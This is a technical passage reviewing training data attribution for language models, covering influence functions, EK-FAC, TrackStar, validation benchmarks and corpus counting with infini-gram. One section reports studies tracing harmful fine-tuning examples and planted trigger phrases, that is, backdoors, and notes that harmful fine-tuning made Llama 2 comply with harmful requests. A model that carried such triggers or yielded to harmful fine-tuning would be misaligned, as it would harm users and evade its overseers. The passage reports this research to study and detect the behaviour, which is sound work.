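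Redundancy causes the much larger error in the last row. The prediction is the sum of the four separate effects, but the true change is five times as large. A larger dataset doesn't fix this if the redundant examples still make up most of the evidence on a question.

### Approximating it for large models

The Hessian of a model with 52 billion weights would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, making it far too large to store, let alone invert. The derivation also assumes that training reached a single best set of weights. Developers stop training a language model before that point, and many different sets of weights may fit the data about equally well. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downward in some directions.

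Grosse and colleagues deal with this by using the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a version of the Hessian that never has negative curvature. They also add a small positive constant, called the damping, to the curvature in every direction, which prevents division by zero.

With these changes, the formula approximates what would happen if someone started from the trained weights and made $x$ count slightly more, with a penalty for moving the weights or the model's predictions very far. It no longer estimates the effect of retraining from scratch without $x$. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss large reorganizations inside a network during training.

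EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the Hessian one layer at a time, as if changing a weight in one layer did not affect the gradients in another. Within a layer, each token's contribution to a weight's gradient is the product of two numbers, the input to that weight and the error signal at its output. EK-FAC builds one table of how the inputs vary together and another of how the error signals vary together, then combines them to approximate the layer's full table. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full table has 16 trillion entries, while the two smaller tables have 17 million in total.

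The small tables also give a set of directions in which the layer's weights can move. EK-FAC measures the curvature along each direction from the data, which corrects part of the error from combining the tables. Inverting the Hessian then only requires dividing by the curvature plus the damping along each direction. An older iterative method can take thousands of steps for every new question, whereas EK-FAC does most of its computation once per model.

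Researchers still need a gradient for every candidate document, and computing these for a whole corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining. To reduce this work, Grosse and colleagues used a keyword filter to pick 10,000 training sequences per question, but the filter misses text that influences an answer without sharing its words. They also compressed each question's gradient so that hundreds would fit in memory, which let them scan a large unfiltered sample once for many questions together.

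TRAK (Park et al., 2023) compresses the training gradients too. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which turns billions of numbers into a far shorter list while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients. It then estimates curvature from the short lists.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combined this idea with several others in a method called TrackStar. For each training passage, and for each question with its answer, TrackStar does the following:

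1. It computes the gradient of the loss for nearly all of the model's weights.
2. It divides each entry by that entry's typical size, so that a few unusually active weights don't dominate.
3. It compresses the result to 65,536 numbers with a random matrix.
4. It corrects for curvature and shrinks the components that many questions share, such as those that come from a common question template.
5. It rescales the list to a length of one.

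The score is the dot product of the passage's list and the question's list, so it lies between −1 and 1. The rescaling keeps long passages with large gradients from topping every ranking. But the score no longer estimates a change in probability, so it can rank passages but not measure how much each one matters.

The compressed lists for 365 million passages take up 87 terabytes. Once researchers have stored them, they can reuse them for any question.

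### Reading a list of scores

A few very high scores suggest that an answer has narrow support, while a long list of similar scores suggests broad support. This interpretation is a reasonable starting point, but it can be wrong in several ways.

Scores can be negative. For example, a document that names the rival town should lower the probability of Leeds. In the worked case, the predicted effects of deleting the five values one at a time add up to exactly zero, as they do at any true minimum of the average loss, because the examples' gradients cancel out there. The top documents' share of the total influence is therefore meaningless until someone decides how to treat the negative scores. Grosse and colleagues discarded them and called the resulting share a very crude measure.

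Most studies also score only a sample of the corpus, which can make an answer's support look broader than it is. If only one document names the painter's birthplace, a random sample of 1% of the corpus has a 99% chance of missing it. The scores may then look evenly spread because no document in the sample has much influence. The sample has about an 84% chance of including at least one relevant document if 180 documents name the birthplace.

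Any ranking of millions of documents has something at the top, even if every score is noise. When Grosse and colleagues looked for sequences that influenced their smallest model's answer to a question about how to produce paperclips, one they found was just the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. They suspected that a sequence was irrelevant if nearly all of its influence came from a few tokens, and usually left such sequences out of their examples. A high score should be compared with a baseline, such as the scores of unrelated documents or the same document's scores on unrelated questions.

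The size of influence scores is separate from how concentrated they are. Suppose one answer has a top document with a score of 0.02 and 20 more with 0.001 each, so the top document has half of the total. Another answer has 100 documents with 0.05 each. Each of these has only 1% of the total, but still has a higher score than any document behind the first answer.

### The first large study

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Each training example was a sequence of 512 tokens. For most experiments they scanned at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens, a fraction of the pretraining corpus. Their questions ranged from simple sentence completions to arithmetic, programming and role-play.

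The highest scores roughly followed a power law, in which sequences become rarer by a constant factor each time the score doubles. A few sequences scored far above the rest, but the scores declined gradually, with no clear gap between the sequences that matter and those that don't. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question. Even among only five million sequences, the top 1% would be 50,000, so these percentages don't show that an answer rests on just a few examples.

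The scores were also small. A score of 1 means adding another copy of the sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted the highest scores for eight questions in the largest model. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none exceeded 1.

Suppose training documents have to raise an answer's probability from one in a million to 90%. This is a gain of 13.7 in log-probability, which would take 137 documents with a score of 0.1 each. This is only a rough guide, because adding separate scores can understate the documents' combined effect. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the answers they examined came from the combined contributions of many sequences, with none dominating.

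They also tested whether their method could detect copied text. They gave it six famous passages that the model could complete, including part of the Gettysburg Address. For each one, the most influential training sequences contained the exact passage.

The scores for these passages show how redundancy affects the results. The top sequence for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, while the top sequence for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009. For both, the top 100 sequences all contained nearly identical text. The model probably learned Tolstoy's line from such copies, but with so many of them in the corpus, one more or less makes little difference. (The line is also much shorter than the passage from the Address, which leaves less log-probability to gain.)

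### What changes with model size

A question about how many clips a girl had sold to her friends over two months shows the shift from shared words to shared themes in larger models. For the smallest model, an influential sequence came from a legal dispute about the clips that secure an elevator. For the largest, the top sequence was a worked trigonometry problem, and the next was a calculation of the average number of friends in a small group. The influential sequences changed less for simple factual questions. For a question about how economists measure inflation, the top sequences often contained the answer at every model size.

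Grosse and colleagues also took the most influential English sequences for two questions and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of those questions. The English text had almost no effect on the translations in the smallest model, but the effect grew with model size. A larger model can therefore draw on training text in several languages where a smaller one can't, which fits the higher transfer Gaber and colleagues measured in their larger model.

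The paper prints scored examples for both the smallest and the largest model on seven questions. In all seven, the smallest model's example has the higher score, by a factor of between 2 and 27. This would make sense if influence is spread over more documents in larger models. But Grosse and colleagues chose some of these examples to illustrate other points, so they are only weak evidence.

At every model size, word order limited a training example's influence. The researchers made up a statement, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and scored different wordings of it. Wordings that mentioned the office before the name had a high influence on a question that gave the office and asked for the name. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and what remained seemed to come only from the appearance of the name. Translation showed a similar pattern.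 For a request to translate English into Mandarin, one training sequence scored 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first.

If these scores are right, some documents that state a fact barely support a model's answer to a question about it, because they state the fact in the wrong order. Grosse and colleagues caution that the scores describe small changes around the final weights, so a model might still learn to reverse a fact over the course of training.

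The study also covered only part of each network's weights and did not account for fine-tuning. Many of the answers came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models, so the scores show which text makes such an answer likely in a pretrained model, but not why the assistant gave it.

### Facts compared with reasoning

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to compare factual questions with questions that require simple mathematical reasoning. For each of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, they scored 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens against 40 questions of each kind. They divided each score by the answer's information content (its negative log-probability) so that long answers wouldn't get higher scores just because of their length.

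To see how much the same documents influenced answers to different questions, the researchers compared the influence scores of all 5 million documents for every pair of questions. The mathematical tasks were two-step arithmetic, finding the slope between two points, and solving linear equations. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one question strongly predicted its influence on other questions of the same type. There was no such correlation for most pairs of factual questions, or for most pairs of control questions that resembled the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, so similar wording doesn't explain the result.

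The top documents also had different contents. Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 most influential documents for each question's answer:

| Questions | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The 35-billion-parameter model was asked more obscure factual questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, which may explain its lower figure. For the reasoning questions, the answers often appeared in the 5 million documents but had little influence. The influential documents tended to show the method. In the top 100s for the slope questions, Ruis and colleagues found 20 documents that gave the formula in mathematical notation or code. The smaller model's rankings included 18 of them, and the larger model's included 8.

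This sharing is good evidence that the models apply a general method. It is weaker evidence that their answers rest on many training examples, because a single good explanation of slopes could support the answers to all 20 slope questions.

The measures of breadth also give conflicting results. The weaker influence of individual documents on reasoning suggests that reasoning has broader support. But in the larger model, the top documents had a somewhat greater share of the positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, so by that measure the factual answers had broader support.

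Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see the same fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over many documents. This fits Gaber and colleagues' result that their invented facts needed hundreds of exposures. But the greater concentration for reasoning may also be noise. For the reasoning question with the most concentrated scores, the top document was unrelated to the question.

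Another problem is that sampling could explain the low scores. If the models' reasoning depended on a few rare documents, a sample of 5 million would probably miss them. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the influential documents were clearly relevant, the correlations between questions were strong, and the control questions gave different results. It would also be odd for a model to rely on rare documents to multiply and subtract small numbers. These are good reasons for elementary mathematics, but they may not apply to specialized problems that few documents explain.

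### Documents that state a fact may not be the most influential

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched a whole pretraining corpus, avoiding the sampling problem. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text, divided into 365 million passages. They tested 5,415 facts with prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country".

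They compared methods in two ways. One was to count how often the ten highest-ranking passages included one that stated the fact. The other was to take the finished 8-billion-parameter model, train it for one more step on a single retrieved passage, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They averaged this change over each question's top ten passages. In a first experiment, the methods searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences:

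| Method | Facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 77.3% | +0.41% |
| Gecko (search by meaning) | 79.4% | +0.31% |
| TRAK | 0.1% | −0.02% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% |
| Sentences labeled as stating the fact | – | +0.52% |

Keyword search was much better at finding sentences that stated the fact, but the sentences TrackStar chose raised the probability of the answer about twice as much. They also raised it more than the sentences that the dataset labeled as stating the fact. The pattern was the same across the full web corpus, where the increase was 2.11% for TrackStar and 0.83% for BM25. TRAK had done well in an easier version of the task, with only 300 wrong candidates for each fact.

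Many of the influential passages matched only part of the question. One prompt was about the runner Alemayehu Shumye dying in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a California professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. Such a passage can help a model guess a place from a name without any information about the runner. Another prompt was about a man's native language, and the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Partial matches were more common for rare facts, so a correct answer about an obscure person may rest on general associations rather than on a document that states the fact.

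The same was often true of wrong answers. Of 1,592 questions the largest model got wrong, only 28.5% had a passage in the top ten that supported the wrong answer. Many of those answers were defensible, such as "actor" for the comedian Ricky Gervais. More often, the top passages matched only part of the question, which suggests that the model was guessing.

However, the test of influence favors methods like TrackStar. It measures the effect of training a finished model on a passage, and a model that has already learned a fact gains little from another statement of it. A document could therefore have been essential when the model first learned the fact and still score poorly on this test. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that this saturation may explain why fewer of the top passages stated the fact when the fact was very common. They used the test because retraining the model without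 each passage would have taken too much computation.

Even so, their main finding agrees with Nadkarni and colleagues' deletion experiments, in which models learned many facts from text that never named both the subject and the object. The finding also seems to depend on the model, since the influential passages stated the fact more often for larger models and later in training.

### Scoring regions of the corpus

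Scores for single documents are noisy, but averaging over many documents cancels some of the noise. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used this approach on the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, a successor to the OLMo models that Nadkarni and colleagues studied. They sorted its web documents by 24 topics and 24 formats into 576 regions, such as questions and answers about social life. They then calculated each region's average TrackStar score on four tests, using up to 10,000 documents per region, about 5.7 million in all.

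Two of the tests were about reasoning: SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge, which asks science questions. The other two came from MMLU and tested knowledge, one of social science and the other of science and mathematics. According to the project's summary, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), the region scores for SocialIQA correlated with those for the other three tests at only 0.06 to 0.22. The scores for those three correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86. Technical documentation tended to support performance on those three, while literature, conversation and advice were more important for SocialIQA.

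A region's score is an average over thousands of documents, so it doesn't measure the region's total contribution to the model. The researchers sampled the regions about equally, although the largest is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. They also removed duplicates, so text that the developers had deliberately repeated in training counted only once. The average can also hide a single important document. If one document scored 1 and the other 9,999 scored 0, the average would be 0.0001.

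To test whether the scores identified text that the model needed, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning. This is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents while trying to preserve its other abilities. In each of the 24 topics, they compared the effect of unlearning the most influential documents with that of unlearning random documents from the same topic. They repeated this with three random seeds. The median extra loss of accuracy from targeting influential documents was:

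| Test | Extra loss (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social science | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores clearly identified important documents for SocialIQA. The evidence is weak or absent for the two MMLU tests, and for ARC-Challenge, deleting random documents did slightly more damage than deleting the high-scoring ones. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, describes the experiment as a test of what happens when researchers delete the data that most shaped an ability. Its example, literature and SocialIQA, comes from the only test where the method clearly worked.

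Unlearning documents also differs from deleting them from the training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) calls unlearning an imperfect proxy because a model can recover suppressed behavior after training on unrelated facts, and because unlearning can damage related knowledge. A lower score after unlearning therefore doesn't show how the model would have performed if it had trained only on the other documents.

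## Tests of whether influence scores find the real support

Influence scores are estimates, and researchers can check them only on models whose training data they control. Some retrain models on different data and compare the results with the scores' predictions. Others teach a model facts from known documents and check whether those documents get the highest scores.

### The linear datamodeling score

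The usual test builds on Ilyas and colleagues' datamodels. For each question, it has five steps:

1. The attribution method gives every training example $i$ a score $\tau_i$.
2. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data.
3. For each subset $S$, they add up the scores of the examples in it. The total, $g(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \tau_i$, is the prediction.
4. They train a model on each subset and measure its actual output.
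5. They rank the subsets by prediction and by measured output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The linear datamodeling score is the average of this correlation over all the questions. It is 1 if the method always puts the subsets in the right order, and about 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the results. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM* that the test requires retraining hundreds of models, which makes it impractical for large ones.

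Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, used it to compare methods on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. LoRIF is their own influence method, which stores gradients in a more compressed form than its predecessor LoGRA. They used 487 test passages in place of questions:

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Time to score all passages |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 20 hours |
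| LoRIF | 0.343 | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 241 seconds |
| Gradient similarity, no curvature | 0.058 | 210 seconds |
| Representation similarity | 0.010 | 0.15 seconds |

(Representation similarity compares the internal states that a model computes for two texts, without using gradients.)

The scores behind these averages vary a lot between passages. The 95% margin of error for EK-FAC's average is 0.013, which for 487 passages implies a standard deviation of about 0.15. For some passages, the predictions were probably little better than chance.

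A method can also do well on a question while missing the document that matters most. Suppose 1,000 documents each raise an answer's log-probability by 0.1, and one other document raises it by 1. A method that scores the 1,000 correctly but scores the large one zero would still reach a correlation of about 0.95 on random halves of the data, because the 1,000 small effects together vary much more from subset to subset than the single large one.

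Two methods can have similar averages and still disagree about individual documents. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fell into families based on gradients, internal states, text embeddings or shared words, and rankings from different families agreed little. Schoenegger and Roth also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a test where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Between families, accuracy exceeded 65% only for some pairs of a word-overlap method and an embedding method.

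### Deleting one example at a time

Li, Le and colleagues also compared scores with real leave-one-out effects, using GPT-2 small and only 1,024 training examples. They deleted 50 randomly chosen examples one at a time and retrained with 50 seeds for each deletion. Including one comparison run on the full data for each seed, this took 2,550 training runs.

The average rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA. If scores and effects both roughly follow bell curves, the example with the higher LoRIF score is the more influential of two about 64% of the time.

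The true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because even after 50 runs the measured effects contain some seed noise, which no method can predict. But randomly chosen examples mostly have small effects, so the check provides little evidence about whether LoRIF would find the rare example that determines an answer.

### Whether the formula answers the right question

These correlations could be low because the methods approximate the influence formula badly. *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (Bae and colleagues, 2022) raises the more basic objection that the formula measures something different from what retraining measures.

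Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that the usual fixes for the formula's unmet assumptions, such as damping, make it estimate something other than the leave-one-out effect.

Damping, a constant added to the curvature in the influence formula, can greatly reduce a score. In a single direction, the formula divides a gradient by a curvature. If both are 0.001, the result is 1. Adding damping of 0.1 to the curvature reduces the result to about 0.01. A page that the model has already learned well may have a gradient this small, so its damped influence could be tiny even if the model would never have learned the fact without it.

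The damped formula deals with small changes around the trained weights. Bae and colleagues argued that this is useful in its own right, since it can still help people find influential or mislabeled examples. A developer who wants a list of documents to inspect doesn't need an exact prediction of what retraining would do.

This is a good reply for debugging, but it doesn't show how many documents an answer depends on. The data support size is defined by retraining. Influence scores can therefore suggest which deletions to try, as they did for Yang and colleagues, but confirming the result still requires retraining the model.

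### Differentiating through training

Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) comes closer to the retraining question by differentiating through the training run. A model's final parameters result from a long chain of updates. If every training example has an adjustable weight in the updates where it appears, the trained model's output is a function of those weights. Applying the chain rule backward from the last update to the first then gives the effect on the output of a small change in each weight.

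The one-number model from the influence derivation shows the benefit of this. The training values are still 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, but training now starts at $\theta = 0$ and stops after one update with a step size of 0.5. The update moves $\theta$ from 0 to 1, halfway to the mean of 2. If the 6 had zero weight in that update, $\theta$ would reach only 0.4, so the true effect of removing it is −0.6.

Differentiating through the update gives $-0.5 \times 6/5 = -0.6$, which is exactly right. The ordinary influence formula takes the gradient at $\theta = 1$, which is $1 - 6 = -5$, and predicts a change of $-5/5 = -1$. It overestimates the effect because it assumes training continued to the minimum.

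The method also describes one training run, with its own starting weights and data order, so it suits questions about why a given chatbot gave an answer.

To use MAGIC, someone must be able to reproduce the whole training run, including the order of the data, and work backward through every update. One backward pass scores all the training examples, but only for one output, so each new question needs another pass. Each pass takes at least about as much computation as the training run did. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC out of their comparison because it scales poorly to many questions. MAGIC also computes a derivative, so it is most accurate for small changes in the data and can fail for large deletions.

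### Why single scores don't add up to group effects

Even exact leave-one-out effects wouldn't give the effect of deleting several documents together. For two documents $x$ and $y$,

$$\text{effect}(x, y) = \text{effect}(x) + \text{effect}(y) + \text{interaction}(x, y)$$

The interaction is whatever the separate effects leave out, and it can have either sign. Suppose first that $x$ and $y$ are identical pages that name Leeds as the painter's birthplace. Then suppose instead that $x$ says the painter was born above a shop called Hargreaves, and $y$ says that Hargreaves was in Leeds. If no other page helps, an idealized model gives these probabilities for Leeds:

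| Pages | Both present | Without $x$ | Without $y$ | Without both | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two halves of the evidence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Influence methods that add up one score per document leave out interactions between documents. If two documents are copies and either is enough to support the answer, removing one changes nothing, so the separate effects add up to zero. If two documents each supply half of what the answer needs, removing either one loses the answer, so adding the effects counts the same loss twice. A group of 100 documents has 4,950 pairs that could interact, plus larger combinations.

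Datamodels can detect the joint effect of two copies of an example, because a quarter of random halves of the training data contain neither copy. But with ten copies, only about one in a thousand of these halves contains none of them. The linear datamodeling score has the same limitation, so a method can do well on it without predicting what would happen if all the support for a widely repeated claim were removed.

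### Early negative results

Some researchers test attribution without retraining the model by checking whether the top-scoring training examples are of the expected kind. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* with two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral. They fine-tuned both on pairs of prompts and responses using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

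For a harmful response, they expected the top-scoring example to be one of the harmful ones in the fine-tuning data. For a response to a planted trigger phrase, they expected an example with the same trigger. They tried two influence methods with an approximate Hessian and one without any. The accuracy on Llama 2 was:

| Test | Three influence methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
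| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions in sentences | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Arithmetic problems | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| One trigger phrase | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
| Five trigger phrases | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

Li, Zhao and colleagues gave three reasons for the failures. Damping can overwhelm the approximate Hessian, leaving almost no curvature correction. Gradients become unreliable as fine-tuning converges. The size of a change in the weights also may not reflect the change in behavior. Harmful and benign fine-tuning moved Llama 2's weights about equally far, but only the harmful data made the model comply with most harmful requests.

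The third reason is weaker than it looks because the influence formula multiplies the movement of the weights by the gradient of the output. The result depends on the movement's direction as well as its length, so two equally long movements can have very different effects.

These results gave an early reason to doubt influence functions, but they don't show whether the scores reflect causes. A method scores well on this test if it finds text of the same kind, whether or not that text produced the response. Representation similarity did best in nearly every comparison here, but it came last on the linear datamodeling score, which does use retrained models. The study also didn't include EK-FAC, the method that did best on that score.

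### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

Yu and colleagues built a test with a known source for every answer and varied the number of documents behind each fact. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on invented facts of two types:

- An invented function always returned the same invented symbol. Another language model wrote documents of 109 to 170 words about each function, in styles such as tutorials, cheat sheets and test files.
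- A rule sent items to one of two queues depending on a single property, such as whether a suitcase had a red strap. Each document stated the rule and gave eight examples.

The questions used wording and cases that the training documents did not contain. In the main experiments, Yu and colleagues used 50 facts, each with 1 to 50 documents, and trained three models per setting.

If a fact had $N$ documents, they looked at the $N$ highest-ranked documents and counted what share of the fact's own documents were among them. This share is called recall. With 50 facts, a random ranking would have a recall of 2% for any $N$, so a fall in recall can't come from a change in the odds of guessing. On the function task, recall was:

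| Method | 1 document per fact | 50 documents per fact |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | about 0.9 | below 0.1 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Six other gradient methods, including TrackStar | below 0.35 | below 0.35 |

Yu and colleagues then added one-line distractor documents that copied the wording of the questions but described other functions. TRAK's recall fell to nearly zero, even for facts with a single document, and EK-FAC's fell too. On the rule task, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. The number of facts in the training data mattered less.

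BM25, the keyword search, did well throughout because the documents and questions shared distinctive words, such as the functions' names. It did less well in a test by Jiao and colleagues, who replaced names in the training documents, such as Microsoft with Google, so that a model would learn false facts and shared words would be less help in tracing those facts to their source. On an 8-billion-parameter model, BM25's recall among the top 50 documents was 0.31, compared with 0.63 for a gradient-similarity method.

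### Why the scores missed the right documents

Yu and colleagues found that only a few tokens in each document carried the evidence for its fact. Standard methods average over the whole document, which mixes those tokens with a hundred or more irrelevant ones.

The usual loss makes this worse. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, the usual loss is $-\log p$. Yu and colleagues compared it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

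$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

If the model predicts a token with probability $p = 0.99$, the gradient of the token's log-probability is $1-p$, or one hundredth, of the gradient of its log-odds. A model that has learned a fact well is confident about the tokens that state it, so those tokens contribute almost nothing to the score.

Yu and colleagues therefore switched to the log-odds loss and averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. For simple gradient similarity, with 50 documents per fact and distractors, they measured the effect of each change:

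| Scoring | Recall |
|---|---|
| Usual loss, all tokens | 0.01 |
| Usual loss, top ten tokens | 0.30 |
| Log-odds loss, all tokens | 0.35 |
| Log-odds loss, top ten tokens | 1.00 |

The two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points on average across six methods and all settings, but the rule task remained harder.

The log-odds loss also helped in a retraining test on an existing collection of facts. Yu and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked documents and retrained with eight seeds. At the largest number of deletions, the log-odds loss increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference in this test.

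You could argue that the original low scores were partly correct, because an accurate leave-one-out estimate should be small for each of 50 documents that support the same fact. But each estimate should still be larger than the estimate for an unrelated document, and the ranking here often didn't reflect that difference. Dropping the factor $1-p$ arguably changes what the score measures, from how much the finished model would learn from one more copy to which documents contain the evidence. The retraining test suggests that the second measure is more useful for finding a whole group to delete.

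When no document stands out in a list of influence scores, that is weak evidence that the answer rests on a broad pattern in the data. In the benchmark, recall for both of the better methods was lowest where support was broadest. At 50 documents per fact, fewer than five of TRAK's top 50 stated the fact. The list may look much the same when an answer depends on one document and the method fails to find it, as happened with TRAK and the distractors.

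This applies to Grosse and colleagues' conclusion that their models' answers drew on many sequences, and to Ruis and colleagues' similar findings about reasoning. Both groups used EK-FAC, which held up better than TRAK, and both had other evidence, such as the relevance of the top documents. It's also unclear how well the benchmark's numbers apply to pretraining, since Yu and colleagues tested one fine-tuned model on single-token answers. In real cases, researchers also don't have known correct answers to help them choose how many tokens to keep.

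### Paired models with and without the evidence

Support for real facts is harder to isolate than support for invented ones, because a model can partly infer real facts from related text. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-style models from scratch. One model in each pair trained on a full corpus, and the other trained on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a chosen property. They then checked whether influence scores for the full-corpus model picked out those sentences.

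The properties were four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts. For the facts, one pair of models trained on openly licensed text (5.6 billion tokens before filtering) and another on Wikipedia (4.8 billion). Sindlinger and colleagues only considered facts whose subject and object appeared together at least ten times. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first for three different wordings. For each fact that the full model knew, they removed every sentence naming both the subject and the object. They also removed sentences that named just one of the two if that name had fewer than 30,000 mentions.

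| Corpus | Facts considered | Full model | Filtered model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed text | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 3.7 points |
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 3.2 points |

The small drops are the net result of larger changes in both directions. On the first corpus, the full model got about 113 facts right. The filtered model got 52 of those wrong, but it got about 30 others right that the full model had missed. On Wikipedia, the full model got about 660 facts right. The filtered model got 261 of those wrong and about 160 others right.

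Sindlinger and colleagues think the gains came from removing competing answers. Without the sentences about Warsaw, for example, a model may be more likely to name Prague as the Czech capital. The researchers trained each model only once and shuffled the data differently for the two models in a pair, so seed noise may also explain some of the gains and losses.

More than half of the known facts survived the deletion in both corpora. This agrees with Nadkarni and colleagues' finding that models can learn facts without text that names both subject and object. Removing grammatical patterns had a clearer effect. On a test of words like "anymore", which normally need a negative sentence, accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

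For the influence test, Sindlinger and colleagues kept only the cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They compared GradSim (gradient similarity without curvature), TrackStar and K-FAC (a simpler version of EK-FAC). Each method ranked sentences by how much more they supported a true statement than a false one, such as "Paris is in France" over "Paris is in Germany". The candidates were 5 million sampled sentences plus the sentences removed for each fact, so the direct evidence was always included.

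For sentences with quantifiers after "there are", such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the target pattern. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten named both subject and object in the openly licensed corpus, and at most 26% did on Wikipedia. These rates for facts are far better than chance, because such sentences were a tiny share of the 5 million sentences. TrackStar did best on facts, K-FAC on grammar, and GradSim was the weakest.

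Sindlinger and colleagues also looked at what else the top ten contained. In K-FAC's results for the Wikipedia model, the categories overlapped:

- 66% of the sentences named only one of the two, such as Paris without France.
- 19% named both.
- 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these included a correct name.

A smaller number expressed the right relation but with a different answer, such as "the capital of Germany", or with no relevant name. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to a step that rescales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short sentence.

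With precision of 26% or 35%, some of the remaining sentences may still be relevant. A sentence naming only Paris counts as a miss, although sentences with one name can help a model learn a fact. The filter had already removed many of these sentences for less common names. It is harder to argue that a dateline from Buenos Aires supports a fact about the city. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't retrain the model without the top-ranked sentences, so they can't tell which of those sentences it needed.

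## Counting the support for an answer in the training corpus

Anyone with access to a training corpus can search it for the claim and count the documents that contain it, instead of computing influence scores. This requires no gradients or retraining, and researchers can read the matching documents. The search was difficult for a long time because a modern corpus contains trillions of tokens.

### How infini-gram counts a phrase

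Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, described a search engine that counts any phrase in a corpus of more than a trillion tokens in under 20 milliseconds on average. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For the text "to be or not to be", the sorted list is:

1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
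5. to be
6. to be or not to be

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. "To be" starts lines 5 and 6, so it occurs twice. The engine finds a phrase's first and last lines by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes just over 40 steps for each line in a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens. The index needs 7 bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for that corpus.

The engine can also run the tally that the imaginary model used for birthplaces. For a painter's name followed by "was born in", it returns the share of continuations in the corpus that begin with each token. But this covers only pages with exactly that wording. When Liu and colleagues built a language model from such counts, it predicted 47% of the tokens in human-written documents but was not very good at recalling facts. They suspect that the matched text gave it too little context.

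For facts, searching for two names together usually makes more sense. According to infini-gram's documentation, *API Endpoint*, the names must by default be within 100 tokens of each other. If either name has more than 50,000 matches, the engine estimates the count from a random sample, which can produce a count of zero even for ordinary pairs such as "birds" and "oil". The engine could easily miss a lone page that connects an obscure painter with a large city. It also counts occurrences instead of documents, so a page that repeats a phrase five times adds five to the count.

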